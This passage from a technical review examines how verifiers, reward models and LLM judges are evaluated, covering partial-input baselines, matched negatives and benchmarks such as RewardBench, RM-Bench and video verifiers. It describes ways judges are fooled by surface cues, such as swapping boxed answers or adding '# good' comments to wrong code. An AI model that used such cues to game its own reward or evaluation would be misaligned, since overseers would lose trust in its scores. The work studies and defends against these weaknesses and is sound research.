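Computation can increase usable information, I_V, but never ordinary information, I(X; Y). Suppose someone searches a graph, finds a Hamiltonian cycle and writes it next to the graph. An observer with unlimited computing power learns nothing new, because the cycle follows from the graph. But a small verifier that could not have found the cycle can now confirm it by looking up its links. Difficulty can therefore be defined precisely, relative to the verifier. Checking is easy for a small class of models if I_V is already close to I(X; Y),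 and hard if I_V is much lower and rises only for more capable classes.

However, V-information does not distinguish checking from shortcuts. A formatting habit that predicts the verdict counts as usable information, just as a valid check does. One remedy is to measure I_V for the full input and subtract I_V for a partial input, such as the solution without the problem. The difference is what the omitted part adds for the best predictors in the class. In practice, researchers must estimate both numbers by training models, and a poorly trained model gives an estimate that is too low.

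Some uncertainty remains for every verifier, whatever its size. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for tasks in which a model generates an output:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y).

This is the share of the uncertainty about the right output, Y, that the input can resolve. Majumdar proves that no model can exceed it, because a model's output is produced from the input, and processing cannot add information about Y that the input lacks. The same argument works for verification if Y is the verdict.

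Majumdar divides the shortfall, 1 − R*, into two parts. The resolvable gap comes from facts that exist but are missing from the input, such as how much rounding a question allows, and supplying them raises the ceiling. The subjective gap comes from questions with no settled answer, such as which of two poems is better, and no added information closes it. An example from a comment under Wentworth's post is hard to assign to either part. The commenter wants to know which fridge is best by their own long-term values, but cannot write down any test for that. A reply points out that nobody has yet turned this into a computational problem, so it is not a computationally hard one. More computing power would not help a verifier until someone specified what it should check.

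R* is a share of uncertainty, not an accuracy. Suppose half the answers are correct, the input determines the verdict on 90% of items, and the other 10% are coin tosses. R* is then 0.90, and the best possible accuracy is 95%. If the input instead leaves a 5% chance of error on every item, the best possible accuracy is still 95%, but R* is 0.71.

For a fully specified maths problem, R* is 1. If verifiers of every size stop at 91% on such problems, missing information cannot be the cause. The remaining explanations are wrong labels, shortcuts, poor elicitation or a check that none of the models can carry out.

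## Tests that remove part of the input

A partial-input test measures how well a model can tell a benchmark's correct answers from its incorrect ones without seeing the problem, or something else that a real check would need.

### Origins in natural-language inference

The test comes from research on natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a network that was given only the hypotheses. On SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs, it chose the right label 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The network beat that baseline on six of ten datasets. On one of the six, it also beat the best published result, by 86.6% to 80.6%.

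For SNLI, paid workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis to fit each label. Their wording habits revealed many of the labels. The wrong answers in a verification benchmark can have the same weakness because they also come from a particular source, such as one model or one rule for inserting errors.

### How to run the test

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how to run a partial-input test. The tester chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and evaluates it on the reduced test set.

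Retraining matters because a model trained on whole inputs may do badly on partial ones just because they look unfamiliar. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the answer options of MMLU-Pro without the questions, a test on which chance accuracy is 10%. The model picked the right option 23% of the time with a prompt alone and 41% after fine-tuning on options without questions. Prompting alone would have missed more than half of the accuracy above chance.

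What to withhold depends on the suspected shortcut:

| What the model sees | What a high score could mean |
|---|---|
| The solution without the problem | Errors are visible inside the solution, or right and wrong solutions differ in style |
| The problem and final answer without the reasoning | The model can solve the problem itself, or wrong answers look implausible |
| The reasoning without the final answer | The outcome is predictable from how the solution starts or reads |
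| Surface statistics only, such as length and word frequency | Right and wrong answers differ in form |
| Position only, such as a step's number | The labels follow a pattern of placement |

The comparison also needs a baseline stronger than chance if some rule can beat chance without reading anything. On VerifyBench-Hard, for example, rejecting every answer scores 70.9%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives a more extreme example. On benchmarks for identifying which step caused an AI agent's run to fail, always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time.

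That success came from how people had defined the labels. Most of the agents in Naagarajan and Streif's own data failed by giving up, and the convention for such runs is to label the step where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. Replaying the run could confirm a step after which success was impossible for 66 of 596 failures, and on failures of that kind the last-step rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a method's gain over the best rule of this sort. They choose the rule on half the runs and score it on the other half, so the choice doesn't inflate the baseline.

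With a baseline in hand, the result can be expressed as the share of the full-input gain that survives:

share kept = (partial-input score − baseline) / (full-input score − baseline).

The best system at the time scored 89.3% on SNLI with both sentences, so this share is (69.0 − 34.3) / (89.3 − 34.3) = 63%. A share near zero means the model got little useful information from the partial input. A share near 100% means a verifier could score nearly as well without the missing part, though a particular verifier may still use it.

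Some verifiers depend heavily on what the test removes. *Grounding the Score* (2026) describes a verifier for step-by-step reasoning about images. The verifier's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight, fell by 12.5 points without the image and by 19.2 points without both the image and a structured description of it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares three LLM judges, whose prices differ 10- to 17-fold, on seven benchmarks. The input given to the judges affected the results more than the choice of judge. But about a tenth of the source text accounted for almost all of this effect, so a verifier can lose most of its input and keep its accuracy without using a shortcut, as long as the relevant passage remains.

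### Reward models without the problem

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed parts of the input to four reward models for mathematics. Two were Skywork models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The problems ranged from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to OlympiadBench.

In one experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 32 solutions to each problem, first with the full input and then with part of it removed. Its scores changed most when all the reasoning was removed, leaving only the final answer, and generally changed least when the problem was removed.

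A change in scores matters only if it changes which answer the verifier ranks highest, so Xu and colleagues also had the reward models choose among solutions. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters generated eight solutions to each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly, averaged over four benchmarks. An outcome reward model scores the solution as a whole, and a process reward model scores each step.

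| Input to the reward model | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Full input | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Problem removed | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps removed | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of the steps removed | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Problem swapped for a different one | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Without the problem, the outcome model kept 71% of its gain and the process model kept 77%. These figures probably understate how much the solutions alone reveal, since Xu and colleagues did not retrain the reward models on solutions without problems. The outcome model kept 75% of its gain when it was given only the first half of each solution, so most of its advantage did not depend on checking the solution's ending.

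The results for a stronger generator, Qwen2.5-Math with 7 billion parameters, are much less informative. Using the smaller Skywork model to choose among 16 solutions raised the generator's average from 64.4% to only 66.5%. With the problem removed from the Skywork model's input, the average was 66.1%, and a difference of 0.4 points could easily be noise.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on consistency and give little weight to whether they answer the problem. The swapped problems are evidence against the second half of that conclusion. With the wrong problem, the models' choices were no better than making no selection, so their scores do depend on the problem when there is one. Changing the numbers in a problem also changed the scores a lot, most of all on GSM8K. Comparing a solution's numbers with the problem's is part of a real check.

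Reward models that don't rely on shortcuts could also do well without the problem, because a solution to a word problem usually repeats the numbers and explains what it is calculating, so a reader can reconstruct much of the problem from it. Arithmetic errors are visible too. A reader needs the problem to catch a solution that is sound but answers the wrong question, such as one that correctly calculates the price of 12 pens but ignores a discount mentioned in the problem. The benchmarks may contain few such solutions. The experiment shows that these reward models can make most of their choices without the problem, but it can't show whether they rely on visible errors or on habits of style. Matched negatives can distinguish the two.

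Style can carry a lot of information about correctness. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tested whether checking the final answer helps predict a preference label for solutions from AoPS, a mathematics forum. The check alone had some predictive value (AUROC 0.649). Adding it to surface statistics such as length and readability did not improve the prediction, because right and wrong solutions already differed in style.

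### Answer options without the question

The test is cleaner on multiple-choice exams because the options rarely repeat the question. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items it had not trained on. The last column of the table corrects for lucky guesses by assuming that the model either identifies the right option or picks one at random from all of them. The corrected score is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

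| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy without the question | Share of items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 93% | 91% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |

The last column is a rough estimate of s, which in the mixture formula is the share of items with a shortcut. It is probably too low, because a better classifier might find cues that this one missed.

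Wrong options written by language models seem to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to MMLU's four-option questions, for up to ten options in all. This lowered chance accuracy from 25% to 10%, but accuracy without the question rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. It reached 61% on a version of MMLU in which a model had written the questions and all the options.

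Verification benchmarks are often built in a similar way, including the maths half of RewardBench's reasoning category. A classifier trained on such pairs with the problems removed would show how much the origin of the solutions reveals about which one is correct. Its score would be a better baseline than 50% for interpreting the near-tie between Pan's small reward model and the much larger model it was compared with.

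Cleaning a benchmark with a weak test can leave the cue in place. GoldenSwag is a subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag, with flawed items removed. Prompting a model without the question works less well on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

### A small judge that learned where the text stops

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that a shortcut made a small judge look better than a much larger one on the benchmark Who&When Pro. The benchmark contains records of AI agents' runs. Its makers inserted an error at one step of each run, and a judge must name that step. In one run, the agent says that a book is ready to be put away, although it had noted at an earlier step that the book was not there. A judge should have to compare the two steps to find this error.

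Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and gave it one step at a time, without the task or the other steps. It identified the faulty step in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, a text-game agent. GPT-4.1, which was given the whole run, was right 58.8% of the time.

In 310 of the 311 runs, a verifier could also find the faulty step without reading the content, because it was the last step with any reasoning text. The method for inserting errors had left the later steps without any. Xu and Gao fine-tuned models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on the benchmark's labels, and both sizes scored between 99.7% and 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1.

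They then filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning and left the error in place. The two 1.5-billion-parameter judges they had trained lost 98 and 99 points, falling close to zero. The 8-billion-parameter judges lost 31 and 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on the labels, lost 4 and 9. The word-frequency classifier, which cannot detect where the reasoning stops, also lost 9 points, so the added text by itself explains only a small part of the collapse.

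The small and large fine-tuned judges both scored near 100% on the original benchmark, but a change that left every error in place opened a gap of more than 60 points between them. This is a very pure example of a proxy ceiling, and an unusual one, since few benchmarks contain a cue that works 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao give two possible explanations for the word-frequency result. The faulty step may contain traces of how someone inserted the error, or it may state the mistake so plainly that a careful reader could spot it from that step alone.

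### Matching text as a legitimate check

A task can also be easy without containing a shortcut. In claim verification, a model reads a document and decides whether it supports a claim. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, studied nine datasets that form a common benchmark, LLM-AggreFact. They had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for 30,400 examples and kept the 24,100 where its verdict matched the label. After reviewing 1,000 of these by hand, they sorted the reasoning into six patterns.

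The most common kind of check by far was finding a passage that states or contradicts the claim. Checking a procedure step by step occurred in at most about 0.9% of cases in any dataset. About half the cases in one set of news summaries required combining several pieces of information. The share of cases that depended on noticing missing evidence ranged from under 1% to over 70% across datasets.

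Matching passages can be a valid check rather than a shortcut, because a claim may simply repeat a sentence from the document. The audit is therefore consistent with most of these items being easy to check, and a small verifier may deserve its high score on them. That score would be weak evidence of how well the verifier checks claims that need calculation. In one example, a document gives the boiling point of water as 212°F, and a specialist verifier with 7 billion parameters rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C. Rao and Callison-Burch's own verifier, with 1 billion parameters, accepted the claim, although its reasoning first equated 100°C with 100°F. Both verifiers were close to chance on mathematical claims.

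The audit probably overstates how much of the benchmark is simple matching, because it leaves out the roughly 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, which likely include many of the harder ones. Reading a model's reasoning also differs from a partial-input test, because the model had the whole input. Hiding the documents would show how many claims look true or false by themselves.

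### A half-billion-parameter verifier at the best possible score

Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. For a Stanford course project, students trained a half-billion-parameter verifier to judge answers from generators of the same size. The verifier read the puzzle and a generator's full response, and scored the response by how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" as the verifier's answer to whether the response was correct. It then picked the highest-scoring response from up to 16.

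With more responses to choose from, the verifier recovered 100% of the gap for a generator trained to imitate worked examples. It recovered less of the gap for a second generator, trained on preferences between answers.

To look for the reason, the students compared the operators in right and wrong answers. For each puzzle, they listed the combinations of operators that appeared, such as one plus and two minuses, with one list for right answers and one for wrong answers. They divided the number of combinations on both lists by the number on either list. This overlap averaged 0.064 for the first generator and 0.179 for the second. The verifier did best with the first generator, where right and wrong answers shared few combinations, so it may have picked answers by their operators without doing the arithmetic.

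This evidence is only suggestive. Actually checking a Countdown answer takes a few sums, so a perfect score could also mean that checking is easy. The overlap also depends on how many answers are right. The first generator's 16 responses to a puzzle contained six to seven different combinations on average. If only one response is right, the overlap can't exceed about 0.15, however similar the answers look. This generator was the weakest on a single attempt, so its low overlap may be partly due to having few right answers.

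Even a real difference in operators would help the verifier only if it held across puzzles. Suppose the right answer to one puzzle uses multiplication and the wrong answers don't, while the reverse holds for another puzzle. The overlap is zero in both, but a verifier given only the operators has no basis for choosing between the two patterns.

The missing test would train a classifier on only the operators in the verifier's training responses, without the numbers, the target or the reasoning. The classifier would then choose among the same 16 responses to each new puzzle as the verifier. If it also recovered nearly all of the gap, choosing well in this setting would not require arithmetic. If it did no better than a random choice, the operators alone could not explain the verifier's success.

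The verifier also read each generator's reasoning, which may include a comment on whether the total came out right. To rule out this cue, a second test should show the verifier only the puzzle and the final equation.

### High scores that come from inference

A model that does well on partial input may be using the skill the benchmark is meant to test. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the answer options from three exams without the questions. All beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

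The models' written reasoning shows a mixture of methods. In one case, a hidden question asked which item best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. It correctly picked the engine because the other items belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, this method stopped working.

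More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question and answered it. When a model tried to guess the question on ARC, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then picked the right option, and 9% of the time if it picked a wrong one. This evidence is limited because the models' written reasoning may not reflect how they reached their answers, and they may have seen some of the questions in training.

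The same ambiguity affects verifiers. A strong model that reads a solution without the problem may work out what the problem was and then check the solution properly. A classifier that only counts words gives a clearer result because it cannot infer the missing problem. If it scores well, the right and wrong solutions must differ in their words. Those words may still state the error plainly, as Xu and Gao's caveat shows, so someone has to look at which words the classifier relied on.

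### Low scores that miss a cue

A benchmark can contain shortcuts even if models score poorly on partial input. Feng and colleagues show this with an artificial dataset. They add one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, chosen so that only the pair reveals the label. The code words therefore don't raise the score of a model given one sentence, but a model given both can predict the label from the code words alone.

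They also found a milder version of this in SNLI. A model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the items that had seemed to need the full premise. In one of these items, the added noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying. A camera doesn't contradict crying, but in similar training examples the children near cameras were smiling, and the label was "contradiction".

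Verification benchmarks can contain cues hidden in the same way. If wrong solutions tend to reuse more words from the problem, this pattern can't be detected from the problem or the solution alone. The Hamiltonian cycles discussed earlier are another example. In such cases, the test has to reduce the input to a crude summary of both parts, such as the number of words they share, or to a small sample of the graph's links.

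### Cues that a model does not use

The opposite mistake is to find a cue and assume that every high-scoring model relies on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this assumption on inference models trained on data full of cues. They selected SNLI examples whose label a simple model could predict, in most cases from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, they changed the setting in the premise from a green field to the Sahara.

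The hypothesis and any cues in it stayed the same, so a model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep giving the old label. The full-input model gave the new label between 76% and 90% of the time for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% of the time when the label changed from "neutral" to "entailment". The model had learned to use the premise, though not reliably, even though it could often have predicted the label without it.

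An easier check is to score the verifier on the items that the partial-input model gets wrong. Xu and Gao did this with AFTraj, another benchmark of failed agent runs. A word-frequency classifier that saw one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1. Each found 82 of 163 errors, but only 36 were the same. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 errors the classifier missed, or 57%, so it must have been doing something the classifier could not. They tied because the classifier was better at finding errors that people had inserted, while GPT-4.1 was better at finding natural ones.

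Some judges follow a misleading cue even though their internal activations contain information that could help them do better. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark designed so that the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on their activations reached 84.6%, and still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of surface features such as length. This points to an elicitation limit, since much of the information was in the models but was not reflected in their verdicts.

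The GooseReason audit tests whether training makes a model exploit a cue. GooseReason-0.7M is a set of 700,000 multiple-choice items for reinforcement learning. Each item is a real document with a passage hidden. The correct option is the original passage, and the wrong options are plausible replacements written by a language model. A model could therefore learn to recognise the original text and skip the reasoning.

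In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) first measured the cue with a classifier that used five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. Its AUROC was 0.562 over 315,499 options, barely above chance, and 0.416 for code alone, below chance. In all ten code items Xin inspected, each wrong option differed from the right one by a single change, such as < in place of >.

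Xin attributes the low figure for code to this similarity, but options that look identical should give a score of about 0.5. More likely, near-copies of the same code ended up in both the training and the test data. A flexible classifier that has memorised a wrong option would then reject the almost identical right one. A simpler classifier, which can't memorise like this, scored 0.503 on code.

Xin then trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, one on the original data and one on a control version in which a model had reworded all the options. Each copy answered test items with all options reworded, and then the same items with one wrong option restored to its original wording. The resulting drop in accuracy is the "exploitation gap". It was 0.021 for the model trained on the original data and 0.027 for the control, so training on data with the cue did not increase the measured reliance on it.

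This null result is weak evidence that models ignore such cues. Xin trained each model for only 60 steps. Each condition had only one model, so the gap's variation between runs is unknown. With 900 test items, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, more than twice the difference between the two gaps.

The models had also barely learned the task. They scored 28.3% and 29.9% on the original items, where guessing scores 25%, and 21.2% and 23.3% on the reworded items. Scores this close to chance can't show much about which cues a model relies on. Using the cue would have helped little anyway. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves, always choosing the option with the most "original" surface statistics would be right only about 31% of the time.

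The exploitation gap may also be misleading. The restored wrong option is still machine-written, so a model that had learned to avoid machine-written options could reject it and become more accurate when it returns, which would shrink the gap or make it negative. A stronger test would train for longer, repeat each condition several times, and put original human text into a wrong option.

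## Tests with wrong answers that are harder to spot, and with graded reasons

A partial-input test can reveal a cue in a benchmark, but it can't measure how well a verifier checks answers without that cue. Researchers measure this with matched negatives, which are wrong answers built to resemble the right ones. If the right and wrong answers have the same length, layout and source, none of these features can predict which is correct. In the mixture formula, s then falls towards zero and the score approaches c, the accuracy without shortcuts.

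Researchers can build such pairs by swapping a surface feature between two existing answers, or by taking both answers from the same model. They can also leave the answers alone and change the evidence, so that the right answer becomes the wrong one.

### The boxed answers in RewardBench

In RewardBench's maths items, the right solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong solution always puts it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats can expose this flaw. A rule that looks for the box would score 100% on all 447 items without doing any mathematics. Maths makes up half of the reasoning score, so a verifier with this rule would need only 82% on code to match the 91% that Pan's small model scored.

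Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, swapped the two formats. One item asks for angle B of a triangle inscribed in a circle, where AB is a diameter and angle A is 14°. The right solution gives 76° and the wrong one gives 90°. After the swap, 76 appears under the heading and 90 in the box. The mathematics is the same, so a verifier that checks it should still choose the same solution.

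| Verifier | Parameters (billions) | Original format | Formats swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 | 95% | 73% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 | 91% | 71% |
| Skywork-Critic | 8 | 95% | 80% |
| Skywork-Critic | 70 | 97% | 83% |
| GRM-Llama3.2 | 3 | 93% | 80% |
| URM-Llama-3.1 | 8 | 98% | 91% |
| GRM-Llama3 | 8 | 91% | 86% |
| Self-taught evaluator | 70 | 84% | 79% |
| QRM-Llama3.1 | 8 | 55% | 53% |
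| InternLM2-reward | 20 | 94% | 95% |

The average fell by about 10 points. A verifier that relied on the box alone would have dropped from 100% to zero, so none of these verifiers did. But the first model in the table must have switched from the right answer to the wrong one on at least 22% of the items.

The swapped test is also biased, since the box now favours the wrong answer. Averaging each model's two scores gives a rough estimate of its accuracy when the format favours neither answer. That estimate is 84% for the first model and about 95% for InternLM2, although their scores on the original items were only a point apart. The box inflated many of the original scores, but model size does not explain which fell most after the swap. The 70-billion-parameter critic lost about as much as the 8-billion-parameter one, and two other 8-billion-parameter models lost much less.

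Wu and colleagues also tried a harsher change on Python items. They added the comment "# bad" after every line of the right program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one. Comments don't affect what a program does, but the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 96% to 10% and the 70-billion-parameter critic from 99% to 42%. When both programs had "# bad" on every line, the critic stayed at 99%, so the mere presence of comments didn't lower its score. Programs rarely contain such comments by accident, so the test shows what could cause these verifiers to err more than how often they normally do.

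Training can make verifiers less sensitive to wording. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model normally and another to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The second model scored slightly lower than the first on RewardBench's reasoning items (84.9% against 86.6%) but higher on altered versions of the same items (69.1% against 65.9%), so anyone choosing by the original benchmark would have picked the more fragile model.

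### Style and substance in RM-Bench

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench*, a benchmark of matched right and wrong answers. For maths and code, they had GPT-4o answer each problem several times and kept one right answer and one wrong one. For chat, they had it insert a factual error into a good answer, and human annotators confirmed the error. In one pair, the right answer states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave them almost equal scores, 4.48 and 4.47. With an extra clause at the end, the wrong answer scored 4.66.

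The matching is weaker for safety, where the harmful answers come from a different, uncensored model. A verifier could therefore still recognise them by signs of which model wrote them. The best model averaged 95.7% on safety but only 60.6% on maths and 54.5% on code.

Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "normal" comparisons, both answers have the same style. In the three "easy" ones, the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in the three "hard" ones, the wrong answer does. Normal accuracy therefore measures how well the verifier tells right from wrong when the styles match, and the gap between easy and hard accuracy measures how much style affects its verdicts.

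In 2024, the best of nearly 40 reward models scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard maths comparisons it scored 28.4%, so style usually outweighed correctness. This model had 8 billion parameters and averaged 70.1% overall, while an Nvidia reward model with 340 billion parameters averaged 69.5%.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces the results of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on human preferences, with one 70-billion-parameter model trained on English data and another on multilingual data.

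| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in 2024 (Skywork) | 8 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 0.6 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 1.7 | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 4 | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| HelpSteer3, English | 70 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 71.1 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 70 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 80.0 |

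The four Skywork-Reward-V2 models are comparable verifiers of different sizes. From the smallest to the largest, easy accuracy rises by only 1.6 points, while hard accuracy rises by 15.3. All three columns use the same prompts and the same underlying answers, but style helps every model in the easy column. Easy scores therefore level off near 92%, which is a proxy ceiling, and make a model with 1.7 billion parameters look as good at checking as one with 8 billion.

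Normal accuracy also flattens, at about 86%, and the 70-billion-parameter models do no better. This plateau is harder to explain, because style favours neither answer. The way the models give their verdicts may account for part of it. Wang and colleagues also trained a 49-billion-parameter model to write a critique before scoring an answer. When they averaged its scores over 32 critiques, normal accuracy reached 88.5%. It did much better than the multilingual model in the table on maths (93.2% against 82.4%) but worse on chat (76.3% against 86.2%). The comparison is loose because the two started from different base models. Each critique takes more than 100 times the compute of a plain score.

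A higher score on hard comparisons doesn't always mean better checking. *Patterning in Practice* describes a method for making a 9-billion-parameter reward model less biased. The model's accuracy rose from 42.4% to 52.6% on hard comparisons and fell from 87.6% to 82.0% on easy ones. Its accuracy on normal comparisons barely changed (70.6% to 71.2%), so it had stopped following style without getting better at finding errors. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' two 70-billion-parameter models differ by 9 points on hard comparisons but hardly at all on normal ones. In contrast, the best score for an 8-billion-parameter model on normal comparisons rose 11 points between 2024 and 2025, so the low scores of 2024 were not a limit on what a model of that size can check.

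### A shell game with the right start and finish

RM-Bench shows that a verifier missed an error, but not which step of the check went wrong. Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, built two tasks where they could identify that step. In one, a shell game, an object sits under one of three cups while the cups change places. In the other, a series of events flips three switches. The video shows the starting state and each event, but not the resulting state. The verifier reads a proposed list of states and judges whether it matches the video.

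Suppose the object starts in position 1, and the cups in positions 1 and 2 swap, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 1. The object's positions are 1, 2, 3, 1. A "visible-start" negative begins in the wrong place, for example 2, 1, 1, 3, so the first frame is enough to reject it. An "endpoint-matched" negative, such as 1, 3, 2, 1, begins and ends correctly. It is also a possible game, since a different series of swaps would produce it. If the true states are s₀, …, s_H and the false ones are f₀, …, f_H, then

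f₀ = s₀, f_H = s_H, and f_t ≠ s_t for at least one t in between.

Weng and Huang first used direct judgment, in which the model writes nothing and the verdict comes from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. They measured how often the true list scored higher than the false one, which would be 0.50 by chance. In six combinations of model and task, this win rate was 0.85 to 0.96 against visible-start negatives and 0.46 to 0.58 against endpoint-matched ones.

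These six are the clearest cases, because Weng and Huang counted only drops that were larger with the video than without it. GLM-4.5V, for example, fell only from 0.77 to 0.61 on the switches and did not qualify. But in all twelve combinations for these two tasks, the results against endpoint-matched negatives were statistically compatible with guessing.

### When writing out the reasoning restores the score

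Scores near chance could mean that the models can't follow the object, or that they can but direct judgment doesn't show it. To find out, Weng and Huang made 60 pairs of videos with identical first and last frames. The verifier is given the same two candidate lists with both videos, but the list that is true for one video is false for the other. It passes a pair only if it judges both videos correctly. A verifier that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and one that guesses scores 25%.

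| Model | Direct judgment | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5V | 9% | 90% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 5% | 70% |
| Molmo2-8B | 2% | 25% |

Under direct judgment, every model was right on about half of the individual videos, mostly because it gave the same answer to both videos in a pair. With written reasoning, three models gave verdicts that depended on the video, so their low direct scores came from how they were prompted. Molmo only reached the guessing rate, so it may lack the ability. The direct scores, which ranged from 2% to 9%, were not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

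Weng and Huang then replaced the frames with text to find the step that failed. Given a list of the events, the models still passed only 10% to 12.5% of the time under direct judgment. All four passed every time when given the list of states instead. They could compare two lists, but without writing they could not work out where each event left the object.

The length of the reasoning also mattered. When the researchers cut it off after 64 tokens (words or parts of words), three models stayed below 20%. With a limit of 256 tokens, they reached 62% to 84%. Allowing an answer of up to eight tokens, without reasoning, helped little. These models could do the check, but they needed a few hundred tokens instead of one. A verifier that saves compute by answering immediately may skip the computation that the check needs.

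Printed labels and a counter showing each event's position made the events in the frames easy to read. Without the counter, Qwen still passed 97.5% of the time, but GLM fell to 63% and InternVL to 50%. The test doesn't show that these models can follow objects in ordinary footage.

### The same verifiers on natural video

Weng and Huang also tested the four models on 400 natural videos with two kinds of wrong statement, or "negatives". For one video, the true statement is that some jars are partly hidden when a cell phone first appears. The "event-denial" negative is that the phone never appears. The "content-matched" negative is that the jars are fully visible when the phone first appears. For each kind of negative, two independent annotators both confirmed the labels for 383 of the 400 videos.

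Here, written reasoning brought no significant gain for any model. With event-denial negatives (wrong options saying the event never happened), it lowered accuracy by 23.5 points for Qwen and 22.9 for InternVL. In the shell game the frames showed every event, but here the model first had to find the event. A model that overlooks it can reason correctly and still conclude that it never happened. In a related analysis, Qwen reached that conclusion in 396 of its 440 wrong answers. It often described the event correctly when neither option denied it.

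More reasoning therefore doesn't always reveal hidden ability. It helped when the difficulty was combining known events, but it hurt when the model had missed the evidence and one of the options said there was none.

The choice of negatives also affects which verifier looks best. Weng and Huang compared eight configurations, each of the four models with and without written reasoning. Selecting by accuracy on event-denial negatives always picked InternVL without written reasoning. But in a partial-input test, where InternVL didn't see the video, it still scored 74.6% on those negatives, compared with 86.5% with the video. It therefore kept about two thirds of its advantage over chance.

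This choice scored 54.1% on content-matched negatives from videos held out of the selection. Selecting on content-matched negatives instead usually picked Qwen with direct judgment and scored 63.0%, which is 8.9 points higher (95% interval 2.5 to 15.3). The order reversed on event-denial negatives, where the first choice scored 81.9% and the second 55.8%, so which verifier is better depends on the kind of error it has to detect.

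To see which errors those are, Weng and Huang had another model answer questions about the videos and classified 100 of its wrong answers by hand. Of these, 73 got a detail wrong, 3 denied the event and 24 were wrong in other ways. They then had the verifiers choose among five answers to each question:

| How the answer is chosen | Correct answers | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 43% | 0% |
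| By InternVL (best on event-denial negatives) | about 48% | about 17% |
| By Qwen (best on content-matched negatives) | about 53% | about 35% |
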